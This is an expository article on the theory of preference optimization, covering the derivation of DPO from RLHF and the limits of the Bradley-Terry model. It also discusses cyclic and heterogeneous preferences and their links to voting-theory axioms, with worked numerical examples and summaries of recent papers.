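# The learning theory of preference optimization: what has been proved about DPO and RLHF, and what practice took from it

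## Two-stage RLHF and the derivation of DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one". Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a more direct way to pursue the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind assistants such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, developers usually first fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high scores. DPO replaces both stages with one loss function, which is about as hard to minimise as the loss of an ordinary classifier. A page of algebra justifies this replacement under several conditions that real training runs meet only in part.

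### Prompts, responses and comparisons

A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response y is the model's complete reply. A language model generates y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the token probabilities. The model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, is a *policy*. The *reference policy* π_ref is the model before preference training, usually already fine-tuned on example answers.

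The data are triples (x, y_w, y_l), where x is a prompt, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Nobody had to write an ideal answer or score either one, which is much of the appeal, because people often find it easier to compare two texts than to write an ideal one.

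OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used this kind of data as the reward signal for fine-tuning GPT-3. The quantities were modest, at 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

Theorists usually treat the whole response as a single action, although the model generates it token by token. This makes the problem a *contextual bandit*, in which a learner sees a context, takes one action, receives one reward, and then sees a new context that does not depend on its earlier actions. Lambert explains that this suits RLHF because the prompts come from a fixed dataset, a response does not determine the next prompt, and the reward applies to the finished text. The analysis then needs only one distribution per prompt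 over a finite, though extremely large, set of responses, without the transition probabilities and discount factors of general reinforcement learning. The bandit model fits multi-turn conversations less well, because each response affects what comes next.

### From comparisons to a reward

The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r(x,y) and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference of the two scores:

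P(y_w beats y_l | x) = exp(r(x,y_w)) / [exp(r(x,y_w)) + exp(r(x,y_l))] = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, a fact on which the derivation of DPO later turns.

To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a small head that produces a single number. They then choose the parameters under which the n observed choices are most probable, which means minimising

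L(r) = −(1/n) Σ_i log σ(r(x_i, y_w,i) − r(x_i, y_l,i)).

If the score is a linear function of features of the text, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues note.

### The penalised objective and PPO

The second stage looks for the policy that earns the most reward without straying far from where it began:

maximise over π:  E_x [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} r(x,y) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ].

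KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the trained policy produces. This direction of the divergence is called *reverse KL* because the average is over the trained policy. A larger weight β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The objective includes this penalty because the learned reward is only an estimate, and a policy that maximised it freely could drift to texts that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

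In the work that the later comparisons draw on, the usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO generates responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and estimates each token's *advantage*, which is how much better the result was than expected. A second learned network, the value function, estimates the expected result. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. To keep each update small, it uses the ratio ρ_t of a token's new probability to its old one. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the objective as the average of min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_t), where A_t is the advantage and ε is a small constant. Once the ratio has left the interval from 1−ε to 1+ε in the direction favoured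 by the advantage, moving it further does not increase the objective. This clipping keeps the policy close to its previous version, while the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference. PPO takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate new text throughout training and the value function has to be trained too.

### The derivation

The DPO paper first derives the exact solution to the penalised objective. The steps below apply to one prompt at a time.

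1. Write out the KL term, divide the objective by β and flip the sign. Maximising the penalised reward is then the same as minimising

   E_{y∼π} [ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β ].

2. Define Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), a sum over every possible response, and use it to build the distribution

   π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to be minimised is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, the optimal policy is π*.

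3. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

   r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

4. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) appears in both scores and cancels in their difference:

   P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

5. Replace the unknown π* with a trainable policy π_θ, where θ stands for the network's parameters, and fit it by maximum likelihood. The result is the DPO loss:

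   L_DPO(θ) = −E_{(x,y_w,y_l)} log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The closed form in the second step is of little direct use because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which is infeasible to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 responses of twenty tokens alone. Z(x) cancels only because Bradley-Terry probabilities depend on differences of scores.

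The expression β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the *implicit reward*. The DPO loss is the first stage's reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Lambert remarks that readers often mistake DPO for a method that trains a policy without learning any reward. The original paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can take the implicit form after a shift that depends only on the prompt, so the substitution can still represent all Bradley-Terry preferences. This result is the basis for the claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF, which holds only under the conditions of the derivation.

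The gradient of the loss shows what training does with a single comparison. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward,

∇L_DPO = −β E [ σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) · (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)) ].

A gradient descent step adjusts the parameters to raise the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's. Each pair's gradient is scaled by the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the loser being preferred, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute little. In code, the loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under the policy and under the reference, and training generates no new text.

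### One pair in numbers

This example uses invented figures and assumes that the model can give only the two answers about the South African president. The reference policy gives the Ramaphosa answer (a) with probability 0.2 and the Zuma answer (b) with probability 0.8. Among a large number of annotators, 80% prefer a to b.

Under Bradley-Terry, a win rate of 0.8 for a over b corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, so let r(a) = 1.386 and r(b) = 0. With β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.2 for a and 0.8 for b, the normaliser is Z = 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. The optimal policy then assigns a probability of 0.2 × 4 / 1.6 = 0.5 to a and 0.5 to b.

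DPO reaches the same policy without the reward or Z. When the policy is split evenly between a and b, the implicit rewards are ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916 for a and ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.470 for b. Each is lower than the true score by ln Z = 0.470, so their difference is still 1.386. The logistic function converts this difference to a predicted win rate of 0.8 for a, which matches the annotators' preferences.

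At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted win rate is 0.5 and the average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Every comparison carries the same weight, but four in five favour a, so the probability of a rises. When the probability of a reaches 0.5, a comparison that a won has weight 0.2 and one that b won has weight 0.8. Multiplying these weights by their shares of the data, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.16 for each, so their opposing effects on the policy cancel. The loss has then fallen to about 0.500 and can go no lower, because disagreement among annotators makes some outcomes unpredictable.

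The optimal policy gives a only half the time, even though four-fifths of the annotators prefer it, because of the penalty. A win rate of 0.8 multiplies the odds of a against b by 4^(1/β), and here the odds began at one to four. The result is very sensitive to β. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is 4^10, a little over a million, and the policy would almost always give the Ramaphosa answer.

### What the derivation needs

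The example worked because it assumed two possible answers, a policy that could assign them any probabilities, and unlimited labels. In general, inferring the best policy from comparisons this way requires five conditions.

1. People choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. This permits the step from an observed win rate to a difference in reward, and it makes Z(x) cancel.

2. One reward function describes all annotators. This permits pooling everyone's labels in a single likelihood, as though one person had made all the choices.

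3. There are enough labels. This permits treating the average loss over the dataset as the expected loss over all the comparisons that people might have made. In the example the policy stopped at an even split only because the data held both verdicts in the ratio four to one; a single annotator's single verdict would have supplied no opposing push.

4. The policy class, the set of distributions that the network can express, contains the optimum π*. This permits replacing π* with π_θ. Theorists call such an assumption *realizability*.

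5. The comparisons cover the responses that matter, meaning those that a good policy, or the trained one, would produce. This permits carrying conclusions over from the compared responses to the model's actual behaviour, since the loss contains no term for a response that appears in no pair.

Realizability is easy to overlook because the derivation minimises over all distributions without mentioning the assumption. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, trace the closed form to an idealised *tabular* policy class, which has a separate adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs, so it can express only a small fraction of the possible distributions. The tabular assumption is stronger than necessary, though. Gopalan and colleagues show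 that if some parameter setting has an implicit reward equal to the true one, minimising the expected DPO loss recovers the policy that RLHF aims at. A small class is therefore enough if it contains the right policy, but nobody can check whether it does when the network is fixed and the shape of the preferences is unknown.

Two-stage RLHF depends on several of the same conditions as DPO. Its reward model uses the same Bradley-Terry likelihood, usually pools the same annotators, and learns from the same finite set of labels. The methods differ in realizability and coverage. A separate reward model has to be able to express the true reward, but the second stage doesn't use the closed form for the optimal policy and instead searches among the policies that the network can express. It also generates new responses during training and obtains scores for texts that no annotator has compared, though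 these scores are only as useful as the reward model is accurate on such texts.

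## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes and what is learned when it fails

A flaw in the Bradley-Terry formula affects both DPO and two-stage RLHF. The formula assumes that, for any three responses, two of the pairwise win rates determine the third. This is a stronger assumption than the one readers often take the formula to make, which is that people have a consistent ranking of responses and apply it with some noise.

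### Why a consistent ranking is not enough

Take three responses A, B and C to the same prompt, and describe each comparison by its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the chance that the first response wins. Under Bradley-Terry the log-odds equal the difference of two scores, and around a triangle these differences cancel:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7, and B beats C with the same probability. Each win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.847. Under the Bradley-Terry model these log-odds add, so A must beat C with log-odds of 1.695, or probability 0.845.

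Now suppose that annotators prefer A to C only 70% of the time. Their ranking is still consistent, with A first and C last. But the log-odds around the triangle sum to 0.847 + 0.847 − 0.847 = 0.847, so no scores can reproduce them. Ordinary behaviour can produce this pattern. If annotators recognise the better response in 40% of comparisons and guess in the rest, they pick it 70% of the time whether the two responses are close or far apart. Bradley-Terry instead assumes that mistakes become rarer as the gap widens.

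Maximum likelihood still returns scores. When the three pairs occur equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.576, 0 and −0.576, which predict win rates of 0.64 for A over B, 0.64 for B over C and 0.76 for A over C. All three predictions are wrong, though each favours the right response. The fit is worse for an outright cycle, in which C beats A with probability 0.7, because the best-fitting scores are then all equal and every predicted win rate is 0.5.

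*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes annotators for whom the formula would hold exactly. Every response has a fixed utility, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows a standard logistic distribution. Using a Gaussian distribution instead gives Thurstone's 1927 model, under which A would have to beat C with probability 0.853 rather than 0.845, so the choice between the two curves hardly matters. The annotators who guess in 60% of cases need a very different curve, one that jumps to 0.7 and stays there. No curve can fit the cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats a more general case of careless annotation and finds that when attention varies between comparisons, the log-odds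 generically do not sum to zero around cycles.

### Triangle-curl

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn the failed cancellation into a measure of how far preferences lie from any Bradley-Terry model. Write f*(x,y,y′) for the true log-odds that y beats y′ on prompt x. The curl of a triangle is

curl(x; y₁,y₂,y₃) = f*(x,y₁,y₂) + f*(x,y₂,y₃) + f*(x,y₃,y₁),

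which was 0.847 in the example. The *triangle-curl* is its mean square,

I(f*) = E[ curl(x; y₁,y₂,y₃)² ],

where the average runs over prompts and over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. Squaring prevents positive and negative curls from cancelling in the average.

Their characterisation theorem states that I(f*) = 0 if and only if some score function reproduces almost every preference probability through the Bradley-Terry formula. The cancellation shown above proves that I(f*) = 0 when such a score exists. For the converse, we can fix any response y₀ and define the score of y as its log-odds against y₀. If every triangle that includes y₀ has zero curl, the log-odds between two other responses must equal the difference of their scores. The theorem requires the log-odds to have a finite mean square, which excludes pairs on which everyone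 agrees, and the preference to stay the same when the two responses swap places.

A zero curl shows that scores exist, but those scores may not measure quality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers annotators who fall back on a habit, such as favouring concise answers or familiar formats. If the habit behaves like a score, Bradley-Terry fits the choices exactly, and the fitted reward includes the habit. The reward then ranks a pair wrongly whenever the habit outweighs the difference in quality that the annotators noticed.

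To find the cost of a nonzero curl, Wills and colleagues look at *excess logistic risk*. This is the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, including predictors that examine both responses together. For a class S of score functions, they prove that

min over s in S of excess risk ≤ (1/8) · min over s in S of E[(Δ_s − Δ_{s*})²] + (1/24) · I(f*).

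Here Δ_s(x,y,y′) = s(x,y) − s(x,y′), and s*(x,y) is the average log-odds of y against a random y′. Of all score differences, those of s* have the smallest mean squared error relative to the true log-odds, exactly I(f*)/3. The factor 1/8 appears because the second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4. If all the true and predicted probabilities also lie between δ and 1 − δ, the second derivative is bounded below as well, and the excess risk is at least (δ²/6) · I(f*).

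The curl term in the upper bound is 1/(4δ²) times the lower bound, which is a factor of 100 at δ = 0.05. The theorem therefore shows that a floor exists but gives only a loose estimate of its value.

In the three-response example, the upper bound is fairly tight. Suppose both responses in a comparison are drawn independently and uniformly from A, B and C, so a third of comparisons pair a response with itself. Three independent draws are all different with probability 2/9, which gives a triangle-curl of 0.847² × 2/9 ≈ 0.160. The best Bradley-Terry fit has an excess risk of 0.0056. The upper bound is 0.0066 for a class that can express s*, and the lower bound is 0.0011 if the class allows only predictions between 0.2 and 0.8.

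### Why a larger network leaves the curl term

A bigger network can represent a more complicated reward function, but it still gives each response to a prompt one number, so the reward differences around any cycle of three responses sum to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes the same point about embeddings, the numerical representations of text that many reward models start from. Even when an embedding loses no information, a scalar reward cannot explain a nonzero cycle sum in the preferences. The restriction is built into DPO because its implicit reward is a single number for each response. Gopalan and colleagues study a separate problem, the limits of the policy class, which can cause errors even when Bradley-Terry holds.

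Wills and colleagues then give an explicit rate for feed-forward networks. They assume that s* is bounded and reasonably smooth, and they clip the network's scores to the range from −B to B. If the network minimises the average loss on n independent comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − α,

excess risk ≤ C · (L₀N₀)^(−4κ/d) + (1/24) · I(f*) + 8R_n + 2M √(ln(2/α)/(2n)).

The first term is the network's approximation error. L₀ and N₀ control the network's depth and width, d is the number of input dimensions, κ (between 0 and 1) describes the smoothness of s*, and C is a constant. The second term is the structural error from the curl. The last two terms together are the estimation error from having only n labels. R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random signs, and M = ln(1 + e^(2B)).

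Enlarging the network shrinks the first term but can raise R_n, while collecting more labels reduces only the estimation error. The first term can shrink very slowly. With κ = 1 and d = 100, halving it requires multiplying L₀N₀ by 2^25, about 34 million. Capacity therefore removes the approximation error only in the limit, which gives little guidance on how large a network should be. The networks in the theorem also compute a score directly, and the policy follows from the closed form, whereas a language model computes its probabilities token by token.

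The size of the curl term in practice is unknown. Wills and colleagues leave an estimator of triangle-curl to future work, and one would be hard to build from ordinary preference data. Estimating a curl directly takes repeated judgements on all three pairs from the same triangle, but Sun and colleagues point out that annotators typically compare each response only once.

### What their accuracy measure covers

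Expected loss is an abstract quantity, so Wills and colleagues connect it to *contextual preference accuracy* (CPA), the share of comparisons in which the model's predicted winner agrees with the annotator, with half credit for ties. Write P(f) for the accuracy of a predictor f, P* for the best accuracy any predictor could have, and L(f) − L* for the excess logistic risk. Their calibration inequality is

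P* − P(f) ≤ √2 · √(L(f) − L*).

For a single pair, the excess loss is the KL divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities. Pinsker's inequality uses this divergence to bound the difference between the two probabilities, and choosing the wrong winner lowers accuracy by at most twice that difference. Wills and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting bound is a standard property of logistic loss. A small excess loss therefore guarantees a small accuracy loss, but the converse does not hold. In the example where every win rate was 0.7, the bound allows an accuracy loss of up to 0.106, yet the fitted scores pick the right winner in every pair and lose no accuracy.

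DPO predicts that y will beat y′ when training has raised the odds of y against y′ relative to the reference policy. High CPA therefore means that the policy moved in the right direction on most comparisons, but not necessarily far enough. In the earlier example, the reference policy gave the Ramaphosa answer with probability 0.2 and the Zuma answer with probability 0.8. A policy that changes these to 0.3 and 0.7 counts as correct, although it still names the wrong president most of the time. In realistic settings, where many responses are possible, both members of a pair can lose probability while their ratio improves, and the lost probability goes to responses that annotators may never have seen. CPA averages over the pairs in the comparison distribution, so it doesn't measure what happens to those responses.

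### Which scores the fit selects

When no scores are right, the method still has to settle on some, and the data collection turns out to influence which. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write the expected Bradley-Terry loss as

L_BT(r) = constant + Z · E[ KL( ω(y beats y′ | x) ‖ σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) ) ].

Here ω is the true preference probability, Z is a normalising constant, and the average weights each pair by how often the dataset compares it. Fitting is thus a *KL projection*, meaning that it finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences, with frequently compared pairs counting more.

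If the preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the model can express them, and the comparisons link all the responses together, the weights make no difference with unlimited data, because one set of scores matches every win rate exactly. Otherwise they matter a good deal. In the example, the annotators' preferences stay fixed, with a win rate of 0.7 for each pair, and only the frequency of the pairs changes. When the pairs are equally common, the predictions for A and B, B and C, and A and C are 0.64, 0.64 and 0.76. If A meets C ten times as often as the other pairs meet, they become 0.61, 0.61 and 0.71. If A never meets C, they are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.845.

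Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection by training small neural networks on comparisons of 16 synthetic items. They began with preferences that obeyed Bradley-Terry and added circular distortions chosen to leave the projection, the closest Bradley-Terry model, unchanged. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the root-mean-square error of the learned scores relative to the projection fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted win rates fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, while on the undistorted preferences it fell from 6.9 to 2.8. More data brought the networks closer to the projection, but most of the remaining error in win rates came from the distance between the projection and the true preferences.

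The same paper shows that Bradley-Terry is guaranteed to hold if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently, each from its own distribution. The correct score for a response is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the winning distribution to its probability under the losing one. Developers can meet this condition by generating good and bad answers with separate systems. The condition fails if they create the preferred response by editing the rejected one, which Pukdee and colleagues regard as a warning sign of misspecification.

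Even when Bradley-Terry holds, the learner has to recover the scores from limited data, and two properties of the data decide how easily. The *margin* of a pair is the difference between its true scores; a wide margin can absorb some estimation error before the order flips. *Connectivity* describes how well the comparisons tie the responses together. Formally, it is the smallest value, over pairs of candidate score functions f and g, of

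E over compared pairs [(Δ_f − Δ_g)²] / Var over test responses [f − g].

Connectivity is low when two candidates disagree about the test responses but make nearly the same predictions on the compared pairs, so the data provide little basis for choosing between them. For example, if annotators compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two groups, an unrestricted score function has zero connectivity, because raising the scores of A and B by the same amount changes no prediction on the compared pairs. Pukdee and colleagues guarantee an accuracy of at least the share of test pairs with a margin of at least k, minus a penalty proportional to 1/(k² × connectivity), using whichever k gives the highest guarantee.

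They also measured both properties on real datasets. They trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, using text embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested all four on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
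| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but still does better than the two safety-focused datasets, which fits the idea that connectivity matters. However, there are only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. The test labels came from another reward model that scores responses one at a time, so they contain no cycles and can't be used to test how well Bradley-Terry handles cyclic preferences.

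### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that developers use a reward model to find good responses, which doesn't require accurate win rates. Their criterion is *order consistency*, which means that the learned reward ranks any two responses in the same order as the true reward. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward meets this criterion, even if it predicts the win rates badly. The fit of 0.64, 0.64 and 0.76 is perfect by this criterion.

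The criterion also permits simpler training methods. Sun and colleagues propose labelling the two responses in each comparison as a winner and a loser, then training an ordinary classifier on the individual responses. The classifier's log-odds of "winner" serve as the reward. In the example with equally frequent pairs, A wins 70% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 30%, which gives the right order. The classifier does not account for the strength of each response's opponents, so the method relies on reasonably random pairings.

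Experiments compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 runs, using six base models from the Gemma and LLaMA families and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. An existing reward model served as the true reward and supplied the labels, 5% to 38% of which were made wrong artificially. Each learned reward model was used to choose the best of 500 responses, and the existing model scored that choice. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as label errors increased, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

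These experiments are good evidence that a reward model does not need the Bradley-Terry loss. They are weaker evidence that failures of the Bradley-Terry assumption are harmless, because Sun and colleagues made the chance of a correct label a logistic function of the difference in true reward, so the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model. Picking the best of 500 responses also uses only the order of the scores, so the test cannot detect errors in their size. The paper's theoretical guarantee applies only when the learned order agrees with more than 85% of the annotators' labels, which is impossible if the annotators choose the better response only 70% of the time.

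The order of rewards matters less once a policy trains against them with a KL penalty. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward with the right order is enough for the optimised policy to improve on the reference. How much it improves depends on the size of the reward differences. Multiplying every reward by ten preserves the order but has the same effect as cutting β from 1 to 0.1, which took the two-answer example from an even split to near certainty. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports significantly better aligned models after applying a less uniform increasing function to the reward and changing nothing else in the alignment step. Developers can also deliberately discard the size of the differences, as *InfAlign* (2024) does by replacing each reward with a calibrated value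 between 0 and 1 that depends only on how the response ranks among the reference policy's responses.

The size of the reward differences also affects training speed, because policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from the variation in reward among the responses the policy generates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives those responses nearly the same score. A less accurate model with wider gaps between scores can produce better results in the same time, which matters because developers commonly stop after a few passes over the data.

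DPO has no second stage that could rescale the scores, since the fitted score differences directly determine the ratios of probabilities in the policy. In the earlier example, every win rate was 0.7. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives A, B and C equal probability, DPO gives A a probability of 0.53 if all pairs are equally frequent and 0.62 if annotators never compare A with C. At β = 0.1 both probabilities exceed 0.99, and the distortion no longer matters much because the order is right.

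Bradley-Terry can also get the order wrong, even when annotators have a consistent ranking, so the method can't always be defended by saying that order is enough. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.51, B beats C with 0.9 and A beats C with 0.6, so that most annotators prefer A to either alternative. If each pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry puts B first because B wins the most comparisons, and it predicts that A will beat B 40% of the time. At β = 1 and with the same uniform reference, DPO gives B a probability of 0.52 and A 0.34. Lowering β to 0.1 makes the mistake worse, raising B's probability to about 0.98.

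One fix is to model the part of the preferences that scores cannot express. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a cyclic component to a Bradley-Terry score, so that the prediction for a pair can depend on both responses together. Such a model can represent a cycle, but it does not determine which response in the cycle is best, so the developer needs an objective other than maximising a reward. Pooling annotators' choices can create cycles even if each annotator's own choices are consistent.

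## Pooling comparisons from people who disagree

Suppose three equal groups of annotators each follow Bradley-Terry exactly and score responses A, B and C at (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Two of the groups choose A over B with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and the third does so with probability σ(−2) = 0.12, so the average is 0.527. By symmetry, B beats C and C beats A at the same rate, so the pooled preferences form a cycle. As with the earlier cycle, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, although no annotator is indifferent between any two of them.

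Pooled comparisons can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when they contain no cycle, because pooling averages probabilities rather than log-odds. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, and gives an example in which the fitted score ranks the wrong option first.

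### Two groups and three responses

Two groups of equal size judge the responses A, B and C. The first group's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and the second group's are 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average reward at 5, followed by A at 4.5 and C at 4. The table shows the resulting win rates and those predicted by the best Bradley-Terry fit when all pairs are compared equally often.

| Comparison | First group | Second group | Pooled | Fitted |
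|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.007 | 0.998 | 0.502 | 0.483 |
| B over C | 0.047 | 0.993 | 0.520 | 0.539 |
| A over C | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.575 | 0.556 |

B also wins a narrow majority against each alternative, yet the fitted scores put A first, at 0.097, with B at 0.030 and C at −0.127. The logistic curve flattens for large gaps, so most of the strength of the second group's preference for B does not show up in the labels. If B were worth 7 to that group instead of 9, its members would still choose B over C 95% of the time, but B's average would fall from 5 to 4.

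The fit also greatly understates the differences. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the policy that maximises the penalised average reward gives B a probability of 0.51. DPO gives A 0.37, B 0.34 and C 0.29. When people have strong but opposite preferences, pooling their comparisons produces win rates near one half, which the Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish from indifference.

### Why the fit behaves like a Borda count

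A wins because it has the highest average win rate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this always decides the order when the data are unlimited, all pairs are equally common and the scores are unrestricted. The proof is short, and it also works when some responses are more common than others. Let q_j be the share of response j in the data, with both members of each pair drawn independently, and let P_ij be the pooled rate at which i beats j. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives, for every response i,

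Σ_j q_j P_ij = Σ_j q_j σ(r_i − r_j).

The left side is the average win rate of i against the responses in the data. The right side is the same increasing function of r_i for every response, so a higher average win rate always means a higher score. Apart from a rescaling, the average win rate is the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit reward ranks responses in the same order.

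Changing the shares q_j can therefore reverse the ranking, even with unlimited data. In the two-group example, if A and B are equally common, B ranks first when C makes up 2% of the responses, but A ranks first when C makes up 4%, because A does better against C. Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards from the answers of three political groups, and a modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed which answer ranked first.

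Ranking by average win rate also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate their preferences. If the second group chose C over A 90% of the time instead of its honest 73%, B would rank above A in the fit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the rule ranks responses in the same order as average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each response. The two orders no longer match when a minority has much more at stake. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for each of the 80% of users who don't need it and raises it by 10 for each of the others. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it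 out.

Disagreement can also come from the labelling instructions. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of the prompts, one trained only on the harmlessness labels for 3.7%, and an ordinary model trained on both for 25.1%. They propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response and judging the response by a low quantile, which penalises responses that the two kinds of labels rate very differently. The better of their two versions cut the rate to 13.4%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement depended on the low quantile, since the same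 version without it had a rate of 32.1%, worse than the ordinary model.

### What voting theory asks of a reward

Social choice theory studies rules for combining individual preferences and judges them by *axioms*. *Condorcet consistency* requires a rule to select any response that beats every other in a majority vote. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the final ranking to agree with all the majority votes whenever some ranking can. *Pareto optimality* forbids ranking y above y′ if everyone prefers y′. The two-group example shows a violation of the first two axioms.

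Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study these failures in identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that drops the logistic model and directly maximises the win rate against the responses in the data, minus a KL penalty. They prove that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO give the Condorcet winner the highest probability in every case. For any set of preferences with a Condorcet winner, some distribution achieves this, but choosing it requires knowing the preferences that the data are supposed to reveal.

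Chen and colleagues also identify a condition under which the sampling distribution can't change the order. Preferences are *strongly transitive* if, whenever x ranks above y and y above z, x beats z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. Bradley-Terry preferences have this property. The pooled preferences in the example lack it because the majority ranking is B, A, C, but B beats C only 52% of the time, while A beats C 57.5% of the time.

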